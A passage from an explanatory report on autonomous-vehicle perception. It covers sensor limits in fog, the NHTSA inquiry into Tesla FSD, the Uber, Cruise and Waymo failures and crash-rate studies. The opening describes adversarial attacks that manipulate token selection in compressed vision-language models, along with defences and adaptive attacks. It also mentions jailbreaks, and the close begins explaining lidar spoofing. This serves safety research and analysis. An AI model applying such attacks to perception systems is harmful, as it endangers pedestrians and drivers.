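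Their defence ranks the tokens in all four views and keeps those with the best average rank. On LLaVA with VisionZip, this lowered the failure rate from 18.22% to 3.39%. Average accuracy on clean pictures changed by no more than about half a point on any test set. The image encoder processes four views instead of one, so compression saves less computation overall, but the language model does no extra work.

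The group then adapted the attack to work on all four views at once. Under the adapted attack, the failure rate with the defence rose to 12.70%, compared with 17.04% without it. Averaging the views still helps against an attacker who knows about it, but it removes only about a quarter of the failures, compared with four fifths under the original attack.

The January paper tested cruder defences. Removing the highest-ranked regions before the model processes the picture cut the sensitivity gap from 58 to 16 points, because the attack had pushed its own regions to the top of the ranking. In clean pictures, however, the highest-ranked regions hold the evidence, and removing them lowered accuracy with compression from 84.1% to 65.5%. Detectors that looked for shifts in the model's predictions did about as well as chance, since the attack leaves the full model's answers mostly unchanged.

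### When dropping tokens helps

Compression can also make a model more robust. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the visual tokens farthest from the model's language features. They report fewer hallucinations and fewer successful jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They suggest that the removed tokens are unlike anything the language model has learned to handle, so removing them makes its answers more predictable.

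The January paper's results for an ordinary attack also support this. The attack cut Qwen-VL's accuracy on POPE to 14.7% with all tokens, but only to 30.6% when a compressor called PDrop was running. Dropping tokens presumably removed part of what the attacker had added. However, the attacker had prepared those pictures for the full model, and an attacker who expects compression can prepare pictures for it.

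These results are consistent with the attacks on token selection, because Gu and colleagues used a different rule for choosing tokens and measured different failures. A compressor can make jailbreaks less likely and still drop the image tokens that show a pedestrian.

### Compression in driving models

Driving models have to process several camera views in real time, so they have a strong reason to reduce the number of image tokens. Some, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, do this by a fixed rule. This loses detail, but it doesn't rank the tokens, so an attacker has no ranking to disturb.

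Researchers are also developing token-selecting compressors for driving. *Prune2Drive* (2025) reports that a driving model that kept a quarter of its visual tokens lost only 0.01 on an accuracy score and gained 0.1 on another score. With 64 tokens, Prune2Drive beat the general-purpose compressor SparseVLM by 7.5%, so the rule for choosing tokens matters. *ST-Prune* (2026) prunes tokens across space and time, and *MVPruner* (2026) is designed for models with several camera views. These are research methods, and the papers do not show that any car on public roads uses them.

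The scores for *Prune2Drive* come from driving benchmarks that measure ordinary performance, so they are little evidence of how it handles rare scenes or deliberately altered pictures. The attack studies tested deliberate changes, but on general vision-language models answering questions about single pictures. In a car, a pedestrian dropped from the top K in one frame might return in the next. An attack that persists across frames might prevent this, and Li and colleagues leave video as an open question.

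Even so, a safety test of the full model does not show that the compressed model is safe. When Li and colleagues attacked LLaVA on TextVQA, the full model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.1%, a drop that a tester might well accept. With PruMerge and 32 tokens, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 25.0% on the same altered pictures. A useful test has to run the compressor that the product will use, at every value of K the product may use, and compare the answers with those of the full model. This is especially important if the system keeps fewer tokens when its computer is busy, because engineers who later replay a failure with all the tokens may get the correct answer and miss the fault.

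## Choosing a vehicle's sensors and detecting when they fail

Carmakers reduce a vehicle's input when they choose which sensors to fit, long before token compression drops any of what a camera has captured. That choice also determines what data the vehicle still has in fog or low sun, when a sensor may return almost nothing useful and the software has to detect this.

### Cyclists on the back of a van

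MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* shows a van with a picture of cyclists on its back. Software using an ordinary camera image mistook the picture for real cyclists. Researchers at Cognata, which builds driving simulators, found the example.

A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows an object of width W at distance Z with a width of

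w = f W / Z

A printed cyclist 30 centimetres wide on a van 10 metres ahead therefore covers as many pixels as a real cyclist 60 centimetres wide at 20 metres. The two can also match in later frames. If the car closes on the van at 5 metres per second, the printed cyclist grows in the image exactly as fast as a real one that the car approaches at 10 metres per second. The camera image still contains indirect clues, such as the outline of the van.

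Lidar makes it easy to tell a cyclist printed on a van's doors from a real one. Its points on the printed cyclist lie in the same plane as those on the doors around it. Beams passing to either side of a real cyclist would hit something farther away.

Danny Atsmon, Cognata's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that lidar cannot sense glass or tell a red traffic light from a green one, and that radar senses mainly metal. The radar claim is a simplification, since radar also detects people, though more weakly.

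| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Inferred | Measured | Measured |
| Speed of other objects | Inferred from several frames | Usually inferred from several scans | Measured along the line of sight |
| Colour | Yes | No | No |
| Fine shape | Good | Coarser with distance | Poor |
| Sun glare | Can blank out part of the image | Little effect | Almost no effect |
| Dense fog or dust | Loses contrast | Loses signal, picks up false points | Little effect |

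Adding a second type of sensor does not guarantee that a vehicle will detect an obstacle. Tesla's system used both radar and cameras when one of its cars failed to distinguish a truck's trailer from a bright sky and crashed, killing the car's driver.

### How far each sensor reaches in fog

Fog scatters light from an object out of the camera's line of sight and scatters daylight into it. Under Koschmieder's law, a standard formula from 1924, contrast falls with distance d as

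C(d) = C₀ e^(−σd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and σ measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes σ about 3 divided by the visibility. Suppose the visibility is 100 metres and a dark car would differ from its background by 150 brightness levels in clear air. The difference shrinks to about 33 levels at 50 metres, 7 at 100 metres and 2 at 150 metres, where sensor noise can hide it.

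Most car lidars use near-infrared light, which fog scatters about as strongly as visible light, and each pulse crosses the fog twice. In the same fog, the reflection from an object 50 metres away is 5% as strong as it would be in clear air, and at 100 metres it is 0.25% as strong. A lidar that receives more signal than it needs in clear air may therefore still work in light fog but fail in dense fog. Droplets close to the car also reflect some of the pulse and can produce false points.

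Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets and fine dust are usually hundreds of times smaller, so the waves pass through with little loss. Radar and lidar both supply their own signal, which is an advantage in glare.

These calculations predict that radar will keep working in fog and dust in which cameras fail. They do not show how a particular car will perform, which also depends on its transmitter power, dirt on its sensors and its software. Testing all three sensors in the same fog, at a known density, would provide stronger evidence.

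### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. InsideEVs described Tesla as the only carmaker to have abandoned both radar and lidar. With the change, Tesla introduced degradation detection, which should warn the driver when the cameras' visibility is too poor.

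On 17 October 2024, the regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is normally the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months. The inquiry now covers nine crashes and 3,203,754 vehicles, including two more model years, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The pedestrian's death is still the only fatality. Investigators also planned to analyse six other possibly related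 incidents.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

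The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. The count is also a poor measure of risk, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in fog, glare or dust, or how often people crash in the same conditions. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for its mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by weather.

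### Losing sight, and failing to detect it

The investigation concerns two failures that need different remedies. First, in additional crashes investigators found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek applies this description to the crashes in general, but it cannot fit all nine because the fatal one involved a pedestrian. Second, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that common conditions had impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact.

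A car that the cameras miss does not appear in the object list, so a clear, empty road and a foggy road with a hidden car can produce the same list. A degradation detector only has to detect signs that a car could be hidden, such as a block of saturated pixels or lane markings that fade out sooner than usual.

The system also has to alert the driver early. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 2 seconds to take over and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 111 metres before stopping. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 50 metres away, the driver can stop in time only at speeds up to about 57 km/h. At motorway speed, an alert triggered when the obstacle becomes visible is too late, so the system has to react to the fog.

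Early alerts lead to more false alarms. Suppose a detector separates good from poor visibility with a d′ of 3, using the measure from the inattentional blindness experiments, and the cameras are impaired in 100 out of 100,000 minutes of driving. The results depend on where its designers set the threshold for an alert:

| False alarm rate in good visibility | Impaired minutes detected | False alarms | Correct alarms |
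|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 4,995 | 91 |
| 1% | 75% | 999 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 100 | 46 |

Even with the strictest threshold, about two thirds of the alarms are false, and the detector misses more than half of the impaired minutes. A carmaker might choose a strict threshold to avoid annoying drivers. Better separation between impaired and unimpaired conditions would ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed impairment, and a second type of sensor can help by detecting objects that the cameras miss.

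### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests. Several parts concern this trade-off. The agency asks for counts of correct and false detections, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the time between the first sign of an obscured view and the driver's alert. It also asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and whether changes that reduced false braking made it miss more real hazards.

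In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away might hear a chime but miss a yellow message, so the agency also asks what testing Tesla did to see whether drivers could notice the alert and respond.

The request in NHTSA's July letter that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted in answer to the agency's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). NHTSA wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for related messages, test records and technical reports.

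The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. The document's title doesn't prove this, because it could belong to a study of many crashes, an account of one incident or an engineer's argument that colleagues rejected. The regulator's interest is a better reason to think the document matters, because its investigators have read it, but they have not said what it contains.

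Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension, which moved the deadline for the answer about false braking to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to find and compile information. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way.

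### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that a second sensor can make a car less safe. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote in a message that Electrek published. In terms of information, an extra sensor cannot have this effect. If X₁ is the camera data, X₂ the radar data and Y the state of the road, then

I(Y; X₁, X₂) ≥ I(Y; X₁)

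because software could always ignore the radar.

Musk's claim can still be true of a particular product. Many older car radars measure height poorly, so a metal bridge above the road can resemble a stopped vehicle in the lane. Software that relies on the radar may brake for the bridge. Software that always follows the camera when the two disagree gains nothing from radar in fog, when radar would help most. Combining the two well requires estimating how reliable each sensor is at that moment, so a car with several sensors needs degradation detection too.

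In the same exchange, Musk agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Fred Lambert, the Electrek editor who received the messages, replied that it did, and Musk didn't respond to that point. Lambert later wrote that Musk had admitted radar with cameras is safer, but left out the condition that the radar be high-resolution. Lambert also says that Tesla's engineers reportedly warned against removing radar.

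Another argument for using only cameras is that it saves money and computation. Manufacturers have to buy, wire and calibrate each extra sensor, and its data adds to what the vehicle's computer must process in a short time. These savings justify fitting fewer sensors only if safety does not suffer.

Tesla's method for handling glare is what it calls direct photon counting. Tesla claimed on an earnings call in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras, according to NHTSA's summary of the first phase of its inquiry. The name suggests that the network receives sensor readings before the image processor turns them into an ordinary picture. That could help considerably, because a 12-bit reading has 4,096 levels and an 8-bit picture has 256, so bright areas that look identical in the picture may still differ in the reading. But direct photon counting cannot distinguish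 between areas where the sensor itself has reached its maximum, like the white van outside the tunnel, or restore contrast that fog or dust removed before the light reached the lens.

Outsiders cannot use the investigation's public file to check how well photon counting works. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to withhold a presentation on it, on the grounds that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for test results, the cars that have the feature and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. NHTSA also asks for the maximum distance at which Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Comparing those distances with the same measurements for radar and lidar would test the case for cameras much better than the crash count does. The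 agency's summaries don't show whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Musk's best-known argument for camera-only cars is that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a capable neural network should be enough. The argument is weaker in fog, where people also crash and simulator studies disagree about whether they slow down. But a careful driver can notice that the road ahead has disappeared and leave more room. The comparison with human drivers therefore supports a camera-only car only if the car can do the same, and NHTSA doubts that it can.

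Tesla's FSD still depends on its driver to notice what the cameras miss. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes of 21 November, in which Tesla claims a new vision encoder, 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases and improved speed control in bad weather. Tesla also says that driver monitoring has become less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. In the October crash that Digital Trends describes, a Tesla entered a closed freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

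## How driving software filters objects and events

The Tesla investigation concerns cameras with a poor view, but driving software discards most of what its sensors pick up even when the view is clear. Detectors propose far more objects than a street contains, and the software has to remove the extras before it can plan a path. Each filter prevents some needless braking, which can cause crashes, but it can also remove something important.

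### Scores, boxes and types

A detector gives each candidate object a box, a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then deletes candidates that score below a threshold. Suppose a detector marks ten candidate pedestrians in one image. Six are people, with scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.61, 0.42 and 0.27. The others are a statue at 0.66, a reflection at 0.48, a litter bin at 0.35 and a shadow at 0.22.

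| Threshold | People kept | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No threshold keeps all six people and rejects everything else, because the statue scores higher than three of them.

Detectors also tend to propose several boxes for one object. The usual remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. The measure of overlap is

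IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

A program can mistake two people walking close together for duplicate detections of one person. If each person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one box is 10 pixels to the right of the other, the boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, a ratio of 0.6. A program with a limit of 0.5 would delete one of the boxes. A limit of 0.7 would keep both, but it would also keep more duplicate boxes around single people.

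Much driving software uses an object's type to predict its movement. A car will probably follow its lane, and a pedestrian may step off the kerb. A person pushing a bicycle does not fit well into either "pedestrian" or "bicycle". The type "other" avoids a false label, but the prediction software can infer little from it about where the object will go.

### Movement, memory and relevance

Detections flicker from frame to frame, so a tracker links them over time. It predicts where each known object should be next, matches the prediction with a nearby detection and combines the two:

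new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when measurements are noisy. Many trackers add an object to the list only after several detections. Suppose the rule requires three detections in five frames, and the detector finds a real pedestrian in 60% of frames and a phantom in 10%. The rule then admits 68% of the pedestrians within five frames but fewer than 1% of the phantoms. The real benefit is smaller, because a reflection that resembles a person in one frame often does so in the next. The car also keeps moving while the tracker waits for more detections. At ten frames a second, the fifth frame comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 72 km/h travels 8 metres in that time.

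A tracker needs an object's past positions to estimate its speed. If each position has a typical error of 5 centimetres, two positions 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with an error of about 0.7 metres per second, half of walking pace. Positions a full second apart reduce the error to 0.07 metres per second. Software that deletes a track and starts again therefore loses its best evidence of which way a person is walking.

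Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line of sight. A stationary object at an angle θ from the car's direction of travel approaches at

v cos θ

where v is the car's own speed. The road surface, signs and parked cars all fit this pattern, and a car's software may ignore such returns to avoid braking for a bridge or a manhole cover. A fire engine stopped in the lane also fits it. So does a pedestrian directly ahead who is crossing at a right angle, because none of that person's movement is towards the car. Many older cruise control systems relied on radar and could fail to brake for stationary vehicles, a limitation that owners' manuals warned about.

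The last filter estimates whether an object matters. Software may disregard an object whose predicted path stays clear of the car's, or one that would do no harm in a collision, such as a plastic bag. This estimate can be wrong even if the software has measured the object's position and shape correctly.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor faults.

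| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
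| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The static predictions came from a design rule. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. If the new type stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that the object had a typical goal, such as following its lane. Objects of type "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software therefore kept discarding the positions that showed Herzberg walking steadily across the road.

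According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no provision for jaywalkers. This does not quite match the report's description of the software's rules. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The missing provision therefore explains the poor path prediction better than it explains the wrong labels.

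The software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away, based on the recorded speeds. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how fast the braking could build up. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction even then could have prevented the crash.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that it could not avoid within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard and the human operator could intervene, but it did not alert the operator at that point. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software still could not avoid a collision within the limits, and its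 design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the severity of an impact.

Police found that the car itself could brake at an average of 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had 22 metres left. Brakes take time to respond, so a crash might still have happened. But with a response time of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 km/h instead of the actual speed of about 63 km/h.

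All three kinds of error occurred in Tempe. The software misclassified Herzberg, discarded her earlier positions, and delayed braking after correctly predicting a collision. Discarding her positions seems the most serious error, because they showed that she was moving across the road, which was a reason to slow down however the software classified her.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

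Volvo, which built the car, also simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have performed. In the simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber had disabled the braking system during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the two could interfere.

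The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The operator had spent 5 of the last 6 seconds looking down towards where she had placed her phone. The filter relied on her to catch its mistakes, but the car's long stretches of competent driving gave her little reason to watch.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi's perception software had accurately detected, classified and tracked her until that collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi then hit her at about 30 km/h, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, started again and dragged her about 6 metres, as Luu recounts in notes on the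 investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent found: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's own position. The software classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car because it clears the road, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

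Exponent also found that a side camera had captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. The main error was therefore that the software misinterpreted data the car had. When the object list contains no pedestrian, the road is normally clear, but here the software should have concluded that a person had disappeared at the moment of impact. A rule that treated such a disappearance as an emergency could have kept the car still without recognising her legs.

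Cruise, the company under investigation, paid for this evidence, which weakens it. Stanford CIS (2024) describes the technical report as heavily redacted and Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) based his separate analysis of the crash mostly on the same material, so it isn't an independent check of the underlying data. However, the findings are unflattering to Cruise, so the company is less likely to have invented them.

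### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has driven far more miles without a person at the wheel than Uber or Cruise did, and its recalls are the longest public record of such errors. It owns the cars and fixes most faults by changing software or restricting where the cars may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck, February 2024 | 444 | Two hit the same truck | Misread movement |
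| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | One hit a pole | Misread importance |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit roadway barriers | Not clear |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on too early | Wrong action |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water without stopping | Wrong action |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into closed zones | Misread, wrong action or both |
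| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | Misread and wrong action |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | One drove on when an officer was hidden | Probably discarded |

Driving software can detect an object but misjudge its importance. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at about 13 km/h. According to the recall filing, the software had given the pole a low damage score, its estimate of how much harm a collision would do. The map also showed no hard edge between the pole and the roadway. The software had detected an object there but treated it as something the car could safely touch. Waymo changed the scoring and the map.

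The cause of the collisions with gates and chains is harder to determine. A thin chain returns few laser points and covers few pixels, so a detector may find it only intermittently, and a tracker that waits for repeated detections may drop it. The car's path would be the same if the software detected the chain but gave it a low damage score. In its public description of the fault, Waymo mentions the collisions but does not identify the stage that failed.

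According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down and drove on. Slowing down is enough for a shallow puddle but not for deep water. Cameras and lidar measure the surface of muddy water, not its depth, so the software had to decide without knowing how deep the water was. With the penalties from the truck and school bus example (1 for waiting needlessly, 1,000 for the dangerous mistake), the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from roads and weather with a high risk of flooding while it developed a final one.

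The work-zone recall involved 13 events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six in Phoenix in April, in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed those seven events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or did both. This explanation does not establish how many cars failed for each reason. Waymo's remedy addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a work zone, without requiring a confident classification.

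The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the cars had passed cones, flashing lights and signs. All of Waymo's freeway-capable cars had the new software by 29 June, but the problem returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the next filing that there were eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered coned-off lanes. Nobody was hurt in the 11 incidents. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the quotation to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but his link leads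 to the recall filing.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency cited the three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101, and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the events in May. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states and had no final remedy when it filed the recall.

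The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing's account of a crash on 8 May 2026, in which a robotaxi first stopped at an officer's signal. Cross-traffic then hid the officer and the junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A crash report from Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, may describe the same collision. It lists a speed of 13 km/h and no reported injuries.

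An officer's order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. According to this account, the car obeyed the signal but did not retain it once the officer was out of view. Uber's software similarly discarded motion history, and drivers in the simulator looked at a motorcycle and then forgot it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed its update for hand signals on 6 November.

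The school-bus fault, like the work-zone problem, persisted after the first fix. In December 2025, Waymo assured NHTSA that all affected cars had new software. By November 2026, the agency was investigating whether that update had failed, since most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it was in place. Either the wrong priority was only part of the cause, or the correction did not cover enough situations. A recall filing gives the company's own diagnosis, so an error classification based on it is only as reliable as that diagnosis.

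### What end-to-end training changes

Many of these failures involve rules or categories that people wrote, such as Uber's rule to drop an object's history when its label changed. End-to-end training uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust both perception and planning, so training sets many of the rules that people would otherwise write. Instead of assigning a woman pushing a bicycle to one of four types, a network can pass on a list of numbers that reflects both the person and the wheels. A detection too faint to pass a fixed threshold can still make the car slow slightly.

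Apperceptive considers end-to-end learning promising because many useful judgements in driving, such as whether a person at the kerb intends to cross, have no objectively correct label. A conventional detector learns from labels that people have marked as right or wrong, whereas perception in an end-to-end system can learn whatever helps planning. But Apperceptive also expects problems, because designers who don't know which questions a driver needs to answer cannot be confident that the network has learned to answer them. They also need an explicit target for good driving before they can work backwards to what perception should supply.

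Driving networks trained end to end still filter their input. Flooded roads and hand signals are rare in recorded drives, so they have little influence on what a network learns to keep. Engineers can add such scenes to the training data, but they have to think of them first, just as they did when they wrote rules.

The change also makes failures harder to explain. NTSB investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the software had recorded an object type and a predicted path at each moment. Learned numbers have no such labels, so investigators would have to test what information they contain, or replay the crash with altered inputs and compare the car's responses. Systems that produce an object list alongside the learned numbers, as Waymo's does, keep some of this record, although the list may not show what determined the car's path.

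### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Recalls show how a driving system fails, but people also drive into floods and closed lanes, so a fair comparison needs rates. In late 2025 Waymo claimed 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By September 2026, according to Rivers, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

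The most detailed published study is by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash studied.

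Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 2 claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 92%. With only two claims, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 72% to 99%, though even 72% would be a large improvement. Using claims also avoids one problem with police records, which miss many minor crashes by human drivers.

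Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the company supplied the mileage. Outsiders can partly check the crash counts because US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data showing that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but it had also put more cars on the road. The falling rate is encouraging, but it does not show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

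The comparison depends on which drivers and roads it includes. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so beating it does not prove that Waymo beats a sober person in a new car. The two studies also cover surface streets, and Waymo did not open freeways to the public until November 2025. Their results therefore cannot resolve the California DMV's concerns.

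Fatal crashes are too rare for these studies to show whether driving software reduces them. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A company would need about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower.

Most of the events behind the recalls also don't affect the crash rate. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision, and miles driven past roadworkers without hitting anyone count as safe. Such errors can also come in groups because the cars share software. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May, and in December 2023 two cars hit the same towed truck within minutes of each other. The average rate can therefore be low even when several failures happen in one place on one day.

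The cars' software also changes faster than evidence about it accumulates. The school-bus behaviour first appeared with a release in August 2025, after the cars had driven tens of millions of miles on earlier versions. Those miles were included in the average, but the fault could not have shown up in them.

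## Deliberate attacks on vehicle perception

Crash statistics describe ordinary traffic, in which hardly anyone tries to deceive a car. An attacker can search for an input that the software handles badly and then present it to the car, so a weakness too rare to affect the crash rate can still be dangerous. Researchers have attacked almost every stage of a driving system, from lidar's laser pulses to the words on a road sign. Many report high success rates, but they often tested a single component under conditions they controlled.

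### False and missing lidar points

A lidar calculates distance from the time its laser pulse takes to return:

d = c t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. The calculation assumes that the returning light came from the lidar itself. If light from an attacker's laser arrives 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the sensor records a point 5 metres away, even on an empty road.

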